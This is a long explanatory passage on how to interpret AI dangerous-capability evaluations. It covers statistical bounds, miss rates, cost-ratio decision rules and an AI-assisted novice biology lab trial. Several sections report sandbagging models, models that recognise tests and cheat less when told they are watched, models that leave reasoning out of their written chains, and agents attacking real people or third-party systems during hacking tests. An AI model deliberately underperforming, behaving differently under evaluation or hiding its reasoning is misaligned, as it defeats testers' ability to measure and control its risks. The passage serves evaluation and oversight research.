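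The same training caused false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team kept accusing it. The trustworthy comparison model also gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests helped none of them and lowered most of their scores.

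Taylor and colleagues tried further methods after learning which models were sandbagging. One was adding random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt whatever holds its performance back. The best noisy version beat the normal one by about 9% on tasks where the models sandbagged and 4% on tasks where they didn't, which is too small and irregular a difference to rely on. They also used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Some features looked suspicious in the sandbagging models, but one linked to refusing unethical requests was also prominent in the original, harmless model, which wasn't refusing anything.

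Ten models (including those from an easier practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method works. In the practice game, the team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no harmless ones. The final game was deliberately hard, and it represents a malicious developer better than it represents a model that sandbags for its own ends. Such a model might have to reason about whether to sandbag, and testers who read that reasoning might catch it. It might also resist retraining in ways that the game's models did not.

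The game still supports Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. To detect it, testers must work out whether a model's score rose because it stopped sandbagging or because it learned something new, but they often don't need to know this to judge how dangerous the model is. If training on one worked example takes a model from 20% to 55% on a hacking test, a user who can train it may get the same result. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, compared with 35 from training, so some of the training gain was probably new skill. Even so, an ability that appears after slight training counts as a latent capability whether or not the model was hiding it, unless the example gave away the answer, as it did in noughts and crosses.

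### Scores worse than guessing

Neuropsychologists can catch patients who fake memory loss, for example by showing them a series of pictures and later asking, for each one, which of two pictures they saw. Someone who remembers nothing will guess and get about half right. Guessing produces 35 or fewer right answers out of 100 less than 0.2% of the time, so a patient who scores 35 almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

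*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would give 10%. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

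When told to do badly, Qwen and Phi gave the same answers as before to most questions. Llama followed the instruction, but it seems to have done so by favouring certain letters. It chose E or F for 58% of its answers, regardless of which option was correct. Under the same instruction, its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers, but the instruction to "do badly" didn't lead them to do so. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3%. Cacioli suggests watching instead for sudden changes in which answer letters a model prefers. This would have exposed Llama at once.

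More capable models might respond to the same instruction by avoiding the right answers, and the test could then catch them. But the test misses most people who fake an impairment, because few of them score below chance, so clinicians combine it with other tests. Comparing scores with chance also doesn't work for many of the most important tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model has almost no chance of passing them by guessing. A model that fails every attempt to take over a simulated company network scores zero, which is about what guessing would produce.

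### Recognising a test

Awareness of being tested is separate from sandbagging. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, or sandbag without recognising one, as Cedar did whenever its password was missing. But awareness also weakens the evidence from tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it's true, and even a model that reaches that conclusion may not change its behavior.

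Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested influences its choices. A tool reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour alongside readings of its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the tool linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the choices changed, or by how much. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the results slightly or discard them.

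Telling a model that it is being tested can show whether it behaves differently in tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this in a single environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' tentative work, and it measured what the model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. A model that recognises a test of ability might hold back or try harder, so its score could be too low or too high. In Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, some sandbagging scores could be negative because a model may do better than expected.

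A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a good result nearly worthless as evidence of good behaviour. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apollo Research found early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of testing that Apollo expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Bad results are more reliable evidence. AISI investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a hacking test, while often reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks that nothing is real. High capability scores are important evidence too, because a model that breaks into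 a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the network.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did badly, but this is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could manage only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. But if a model can plan more without writing anything down, the absence of suspicious written reasoning is weaker evidence that it wasn't underperforming on purpose.

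### How far to distrust a low score

If nobody has found any sandbagging, a developer could take low scores at face value. There are good reasons to do so. Evidence that models sandbag for their own ends comes mainly from experiments that gave them a reason to, and too much suspicion causes its own problems. The blue team found signs of deceit in a copy of a model that it already knew to be harmless. A developer that assumed every weak model might be pretending could never learn anything from a low score.

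It is also a mistake to accept low scores at face value until someone catches a model sandbagging, because this relies on detection methods that missed Cedar. The motive to sandbag may also be present in real tests, since developers publish safety frameworks that attach restrictions to high scores. A capable model could have learned of those restrictions without anyone mentioning them.

Trust in a low score should depend mainly on how the testers got it. If they trained the model on worked examples of the same kind of task and it still failed, deliberate underperformance is a much less likely explanation, and most of the remaining doubt comes from the ordinary elicitation gap. If they only tried different prompts, the score deserves less trust, particularly when the model often recognises tests and the result is just below a published threshold.

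Testers can also compare a model's score on the dangerous task with its scores on harmless tasks that need similar skills. A model that finds obscure bugs in large programs but fails at simple hacking deserves another look. Consistent scores are only mildly reassuring, because a model can underperform on many tasks, as Cedar did, and leave no single odd result. Testers can also compare gains from training. If one worked example adds 5 points on harmless tasks and 30 on a dangerous one, ordinary learning is unlikely to explain the difference.

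Training on examples isn't always possible. Training on another model's examples may disrupt the way a model reasons, and open-ended work such as research may have no correct solution to copy. Developers then have to allow for what they couldn't check. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers both to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging and to include safety margins for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

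The margin should be wider when the testers could not train the model. Outside testers often cannot, and they are also the only check on a developer that has trained its own model to look weak. Haroen and colleagues recommend that developers let outside testers train models as part of their tests.

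## How much a test result proves

If a model breaks into a test network, the testers learn that it can, but if it fails, they learn only that those attempts, with those tools and that budget, did not succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats a demonstrated ability as a lower bound on what the model can do.

One valid success is enough to show that a model has an ability. Testers have to check that the model did the work itself, without a leaked answer or a fault in the test that let it skip the hard part. Even a valid success shows little about how reliably the model could repeat it. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%. More runs narrow this range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026)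 reports that the model took over AISI's "Zero Energy" network in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time.

### What a run of failures rules out

Repeated failures put an upper bound on the model's success rate under the same conditions. If each independent run succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the 95% upper bound. If the success rate were any higher, *n* failures in *n* runs would have been less than 5% likely.

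For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood-vessel injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

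| Runs, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, also use the exact formula in reverse to work out how many patients a small drug trial needs. AI testers can do the same, but they should allow for an attacker who tries more than once. After ten failures, they cannot rule out a success rate of 26% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance was below 10%, the testers would need about 285 failures in a row.

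These bounds cover only the elicitation that the testers used. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of common memory flaws. Another team gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. As with sandbagging, more runs of the original test would not have corrected the error. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

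### From a score to a probability

To estimate how likely it is that the model is dangerous, a developer needs a *prior probability* in addition to an upper bound on the success rate. The prior probability is how likely the danger seemed before the test. It might be based on the scores of earlier models, the new model's results on related tasks, or the amount of computing power used in training.

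The developer also needs a *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the test result would be if the model were dangerous, divided by how probable it would be if the model were harmless. The developer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio near 1 means the result is about equally likely either way and should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 30%, and a harmless model scores low 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 would be harmless, and 665 of those would score low. The other 300 would be dangerous. If the test misses half of them, 150 would also score low, so 150 of the 815 low-scoring models, or about 18%, would be dangerous. In odds form, the prior is 30 to 70, or 0.43, and the likelihood ratio for a low score is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.23, or a probability of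 about 18%.

The answer depends mostly on the *miss rate*, the share of dangerous models that would score low:

| Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of a low score | Probability of danger after a low score | Probability of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 4% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 18% | 81% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 29% | 46% |

If a test misses 90% of dangerous models, a low score reduces the probability that a model is dangerous only from 30% to 29%. A high score on the same test is stronger evidence, because a dangerous model is twice as likely as a harmless one to produce it.

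The prior matters too. A developer whose previous model came close to the capability threshold might start with a 70% probability that the new model is dangerous. With a miss rate of 50%, a low score would only lower that probability to 55%. Two people with different priors can therefore accept the same test result and miss rate and still disagree about whether the model is probably dangerous.

### Estimating the miss rate

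A test's miss rate is hard to measure because the result looks the same whether the model lacks an ability or the test missed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by building models with an ability they know is there, like the password-locked models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. A developer could hide abilities in many models, give the models to testers who don't know which is which, and count how many hidden abilities the testers miss.

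The rule of three also applies to tests on models whose abilities researchers have hidden on purpose. If testers caught all of ten such models, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. They would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that it was below 10%. Deliberately hidden abilities may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

Later discoveries about older models provide more natural evidence. Someone could record what the first tests concluded about each model and what anyone later got the same version to do. The case of GPT-4 Turbo would count as a large underestimate. But the record would omit abilities that nobody ever found, and people are more likely to retest popular models than obscure ones. It could also be unfair to the original testers if the later success relied on methods that no attacker had at the time.

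Independent retesting gives quicker results. If a second team finds ten dangerous abilities across a set of models, and the first team had found eight of them, the first team's miss rate is about 20%. This works only if the teams have different blind spots. If both use the same weak scaffold, they will miss the same abilities, and their agreement will make the tests look better than they are.

Retesting can also stop people from reading too much into one failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, which is very hard. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model succeeded 27% of the time on one set of hacking tests and on between 14% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard challenges in another, so it could evidently hack some systems.

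When testers can't estimate the miss rate, they can at least report what a low score would mean at several plausible rates, as in the table above. If a developer reports only the score, readers have to guess the miss rate, which matters most for interpreting the score.

### When scores overstate the danger

In the worked example, an assumed 5% of harmless models score high, because models can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure.

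A model may have seen the questions, or close copies of them, during training, and so recall answers it couldn't have worked out. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, argues that testers should report such contamination before anyone interprets a score as a capability. If leaked questions let 30% of harmless models score high instead of 5%, the probability that a model with a high score on the test with a 10% miss rate is dangerous would fall from 89% to 56%. Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score drops.

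Automated graders add their own errors. Jin and colleagues had an AI judge rate twelve commercial models' answers to questions about chemical and biological harm, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of three experts. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated the answers 18.4 points more harmful than the experts did. It also rated the models' resistance to manipulation 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which makes the models look safer. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

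Test tasks are often easier than real ones. Hacking tests usually have no defenders to notice an intruder, and the test network "The Last Ones" has none. When Claude Mythos Preview completed that network, AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. Success on Zero Energy is better evidence of danger to real companies because it has stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it, although it also has no active defenders.

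A written biology question can leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model can therefore answer expert questions well and still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work.

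### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating human experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an organiser of a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models also raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

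Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether this help carried over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half of them studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

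The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and nobody helped them. The main measure of success was whether they completed three tasks that model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

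Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks in the trial, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

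The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the comparison had little statistical power. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so it would have missed an effect of that size about 64% of the time. Someone who had thought such an effect 30% likely, and who expected a null result 95% of the time if AI gave no help, should have lowered their estimate only to about 22%. The trial would have missed a tripling of the odds 27% of the time, and the same calculation for that effect gives 11%.

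Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. But they chose this analysis after the main result came in, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

The trial could have made AI look more useful than it would be to a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately. It could also have hidden some of AI's value. Participants had only eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although it isn't clear that uploading images would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues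 warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the METR post concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

The models have also improved since then. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Rodriguez et al. expect that a repeat of the trial with newer models could find a larger effect. The null result is therefore evidence about mid-2025 models used by beginners, and much weaker evidence about later models.

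The trial changed some expert opinions, though not by much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them didn't change their estimate, and nine raised it. Respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

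This modest response seems reasonable. Beginners' ability to complete three laboratory tasks is only one of many things that affect the chance of an outbreak, and the trial was too small to settle even that. Anthropic (2026) describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high. Longer studies haven't resolved the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time they end.

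### Whether weak tests can add up

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen its best performance, and further training or a new scaffold could let it succeed at tasks it failed. A model that can do only parts of a dangerous task might also learn the missing parts from information in its prompt. On this view, failing to find an ability is not by itself strong evidence that the model lacks it.

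They make a limited exception for misuse. If testers are consistently better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, attackers probably can't use an ability that the testers can't find. Testers may have this advantage if they can train the model further and attackers can't, but they lose it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. The exception doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human found. Training it on examples wouldn't reveal how well it could carry out kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet.

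Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failed tests can prove an ability absent, but an upper bound can be useful without being certain. How strongly a failure counts against an ability depends on the test's miss rate. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, one test with a poor scaffold badly understated the model's ability, but a test with strong tools, a large budget and further training might not. If such a test had a miss rate of 10%, a low score would cut the probability of danger from 30% to 4%.

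Several tests with high miss rates can together provide strong evidence. Suppose a model scores low on four tests, each of which misses half of all dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the developer can multiply the likelihood ratios, and the probability of danger falls from 30% to about 3%. A low score on a single test with a 10% miss rate would reduce it slightly less. However, using four tests also causes more false alarms, because about 19% of harmless models would score high on at least one.

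Likelihood ratios suit this purpose better than upper bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism, because each bound is the worst plausible value. A developer that multiplied the bounds for each stage of an attack would get a more cautious figure than the 95% label implies.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests fail for different reasons. If all four use the same bad scaffold, they may miss the same dangerous models. If they all miss exactly the same ones, the last three tests add nothing and the probability stays at 18%. Partial overlap also matters a lot. Suppose each test still misses half of all dangerous models, but 20% of dangerous models have an ability that none of the four can detect. Four low scores then leave the probability that the model is dangerous at about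 10%, not 3%.

More tests of the same kind can't remove that remaining doubt. Even if a harmless model always scored low on them, an endless series of low scores would leave the probability of danger at about 8%. To get below that, the developer needs a test without the shared weakness. If the four tests relied on prompting, the developer could train the model on the task for the fifth. If they all used written questions, the fifth could be a laboratory trial. If one team ran them all, another team could test the model from scratch with its own tools.

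## Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

A developer that puts the probability of danger at 18% still has to decide whether 18% is high enough to act on. That depends on how much worse it would be to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Each cost is the difference between making the mistake and making the right decision in the same situation. Raising an alarm is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so it costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Staying silent is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so it costs *pM*. Raising the alarm is the better choice when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

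*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

The threshold for raising an alarm, whether about an AI model or an earthquake, depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability of danger. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applied this reasoning to the decision whether to skate on a frozen lake. If the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and falling in is only as bad as skating is good, the person should skate. If falling in is five times as bad as skating is good, they should stay off, even though the ice will probably hold.

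Suppose delaying a model's release costs $500 million, whether or not the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the delay gives the developer time to add safeguards that cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster by five percentage points, which is worth $10 billion on average. *C* is then $500 million, and *M* is $10 billion minus the $500 million the delay would have cost, or $9.5 billion, so *M*/*C* is 19. *M* is far below $200 billion because a dangerous model may never cause a disaster, and the safeguards may not prevent one.

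In the earlier example, a low score left the probability of danger at 4% if the test missed a tenth of dangerous models, and at 18% if it missed half. With a ratio of 19, the developer's average losses are:

| Probability of danger | Average cost of staying silent | Average cost of raising the alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.76*C* | 0.96*C* | Stay silent |
| 18% | 3.42*C* | 0.82*C* | Raise the alarm |

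The score is the same in both cases, so the quality of the testing decides the outcome. This rule gives a developer a reason to test well, because a weak test leaves it taking precautions that a better test might have shown to be unnecessary. A developer that acts only when a test demonstrates danger has a reason to test poorly, since weak tests rarely demonstrate anything.

The rule applies to each possible response separately. A long pause in training needs stronger evidence than another week of testing only if the pause would cause greater losses relative to the harm it would prevent.

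### What each mistake costs

The main costs of mistakes about frontier AI fall on different people, and some are much easier to reverse than others:

| Mistake | Cost | Who mainly bears it | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Catastrophic misuse | The public | Irreversible |
| Miss | Theft of poorly guarded weights | The public and the developer | Irreversible once thieves have copies |
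| Miss | Unauthorised actions by the model | The people whose systems it attacks | Partly reversible |
| False alarm | Delayed training or release | The developer and its customers | Work can resume, but the lost time is gone |
| False alarm | Blocked defensive security work | Defenders and the people they protect | Work can resume, but flaws stay open meanwhile |
| False alarm | Lost benefits in medicine, science and education | Future users | Partly reversible |
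| False alarm | Ground ceded to less careful rivals | The developer, and possibly the public | Hard to reverse |

False alarms can also cost a developer its credibility, which makes later warnings less effective.

Some of these harms occur before release. OpenAI describes an incident in which AI agents working on a hacking evaluation compromised a third party's systems. Besides delaying Astra, the company's precautions may stop legitimate tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an agent runs for a long time. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

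The loss from blocked defensive work should be counted partly under *C* and partly as a reduction in *M*, the net benefit of acting on a true danger. A model that is bad at finding security flaws can't help defenders much, so they lose little if it is restricted by mistake. They lose most when the alarm is correct, because the skills that make the model dangerous also make it useful to them.

Competition affects the harm from both a missed danger and a false alarm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, warns that restraint by some developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead. An attacker could also switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards. If four-fifths of the expected harm in the delay example would happen anyway through a rival's model, the delay would prevent $2 billion of expected harm instead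 of $10 billion. The threshold would rise from 5% to 25%, so a probability of 18% would no longer justify the delay.

This argument is valid, but developers can easily abuse it. It applies only if a rival model is about as capable and available to the same attackers, and the developer needs evidence of both. If every company assumes that its competitors will release something equally dangerous, they may all release dangerous models that none would have released alone. Common standards would weaken the argument by making rivals less likely to release such models, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for broad agreement on them.

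### Moving the alarm line

Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, describes how to balance misses against false alarms when the evidence is noisy. A radar operator who reports every faint blip will catch more aircraft but also report more flocks of birds. AI testers face a similar choice when they set the score at which they raise an alarm.

On a hypothetical test, harmless models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the two groups overlap.

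| Alarm line | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 50% |
| 45 | 7% | 31% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 55 | 31% | 7% |
| 60 | 50% | 2% |

A test's trade-off curve, or ROC curve, plots the share of dangerous models it catches against the share of harmless models it flags at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the developer along this curve. Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that a single test for toxic chemicals can only trade false positives for false negatives, and that reducing both takes a more accurate test. Greater accuracy can be expensive, and Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a single two-year cancer study of 200 rats.

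The best point on the curve depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 30% of models are dangerous and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best alarm line is about 54. The developer then misses 28% of dangerous models and flags 8% of harmless ones. If a miss is instead 19 times as bad, the best line falls to just under 40, and the developer misses 2% of dangerous models but flags about half of the harmless ones. Frequent false alarms can therefore be consistent with good judgement, since the developer may be accepting them to avoid much worse misses.

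Better elicitation could reduce both errors. Suppose it raised the average score of dangerous models to 70 but left harmless models at 40, because they had no hidden ability to draw out. If the two errors were weighted as before, the best line would be about 48. The developer would then miss 1.4% of dangerous models and flag 21% of harmless ones, less than half as many as before. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, similarly argues that better risk measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

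Sandbagging does the reverse. If dangerous models deliberately score about 40, no alarm line can separate them from harmless ones.

### Waiting for more evidence

A developer can also postpone the decision and test further. This is worthwhile if the result could change the decision and a better decision is worth more than the delay.

Suppose the developer puts the probability of danger at 18%, and a miss still costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, which costs *C*. If the developer acts now, its average loss is 0.82*C*. It could instead train the model on the dangerous task and test it again. Suppose this second test misses 10% of dangerous models, flags 5% of harmless ones and makes errors independent of the first test's. A low score would reduce the probability of danger to about 2%, and the developer would carry on. A high score would raise it to about 80%, and the developer would act.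 The average loss would fall to 0.38*C*, so the second test is worth up to 0.44*C*, or about $220 million if a false alarm costs $500 million.

A weaker test could be useless. If the second test missed 90% of dangerous models, a low score would reduce the probability that the model is dangerous only to 17%, still far above the 5% threshold. The developer would act whatever the result, so it would have no reason to wait for the test.

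The harm that waiting could do depends on where the model is in the meantime. If it is on a secure server, waiting mostly just delays its use. If the public is already using it, people may misuse it before the results arrive. In this example, waiting is not worthwhile if more than about 13% of the harm counted in *M* would happen during the test. Temporary restrictions can reduce that risk, and a developer can lift them later if the model turns out to be harmless.

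OpenAI combined precautions with further testing for Astra. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. While working on it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. Based on these results, OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra had reached the Critical level to concluding that it had.

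### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice over longer periods and with less information. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review commissioned by governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared, or even unable to reduce the risk if capabilities leap suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

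The dilemma is particularly hard for AI because models can change faster than researchers can study their effects, as happened with the laboratory trial of novices. Waiting longer therefore produces better evidence about old models but may not reduce uncertainty about the latest ones.

For most risks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and tightening safeguards in response. It warns that premature rules can backfire, and cites airline deregulation in the United States, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, it recommends taking precautions in advance, though developers can still put off addressing risks that would require capabilities not expected soon.

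Deferring a risk is reasonable if there will be enough warning to prepare for it. The paper assumes that capabilities don't usually make large jumps, though it accepts that progress may accelerate. Even without a jump, fast progress can leave little time to prepare. A model first completed the test network "The Last Ones" in April 2026, and models took over the much harder Zero Energy network before the end of the year. A government that began writing rules after the first result might not have finished before the second.

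The dilemma has led to a dispute over "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can make it harder to collect any. They also argue that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users. Some disasters also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth. By the exact formula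 for runs without failure, nine successes alone could not rule out a failure rate of 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

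The cost-ratio rule supports this distinction. Registration imposes little burden even if every registered model is harmless, so a small probability of danger can justify it. It can also help governments judge later whether they need more burdensome measures. Independent risk assessments are more demanding because they require expert time and access to the model, though Casper and colleagues point out that leading developers have already promised many of these practices.

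The two sides disagree less than you would think from their slogans. Bommasani's group reserves its high standard of evidence for highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that substantive rules may have to wait. A standard that makes sense for a ban can still be far too high for a duty to report incidents. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers in Bommasani's group didn't disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a good reason to examine the group's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

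### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The cost-ratio rule combines a factual estimate, *p*, with a judgement about how bad different outcomes would be. Philosophers of science have long debated whether scientists can leave that judgement to other people. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot:

1. Accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
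2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
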